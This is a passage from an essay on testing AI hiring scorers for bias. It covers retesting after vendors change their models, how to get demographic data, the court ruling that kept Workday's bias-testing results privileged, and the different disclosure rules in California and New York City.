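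The AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Retesting works only if the employer hears about the change, so a contract can require the vendor to announce changes and keep the old version available during a check. Where that isn't possible, the employer can run a fixed set of scored work through the model every month to see whether the scores have changed.

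Measuring results by group also requires demographic data, and many people don't want to give their race or disability to a company that is about to judge them. Software can disadvantage a group without using data on who belongs to it, so Workday's assurance that its software doesn't look at protected traits doesn't rule out bias. The AI Act lets providers process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. A separate body could also hold the demographic data and return only totals. Counterfactual tests don't require personal data.

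Companies also object that openness would expose trade secrets or help people game the scorer. The worry about gaming is reasonable for features that are easy to fake, but it doesn't justify hiding how well a scorer works, since nobody can use an impact ratio to write a better answer. American law currently gives companies a reason to keep even this information secret. In late May 2026, a magistrate judge in the Workday case refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data and results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge held that Workday hadn't waived the privilege by publicly mentioning that it does such testing. She also refused to order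 Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction for this reason. The advice makes sense for a company defending a lawsuit, but it is bad for anyone who wants to know whether the scores are fair. California's discrimination rules give companies some reason to disclose their testing, because agencies may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or its absence, when they judge a complaint. A company would probably have to disclose good results to get credit for them, but one with bad results has good reason to leave them with its lawyers. New York City removes that choice for hiring tools by requiring an independent audit and publication.
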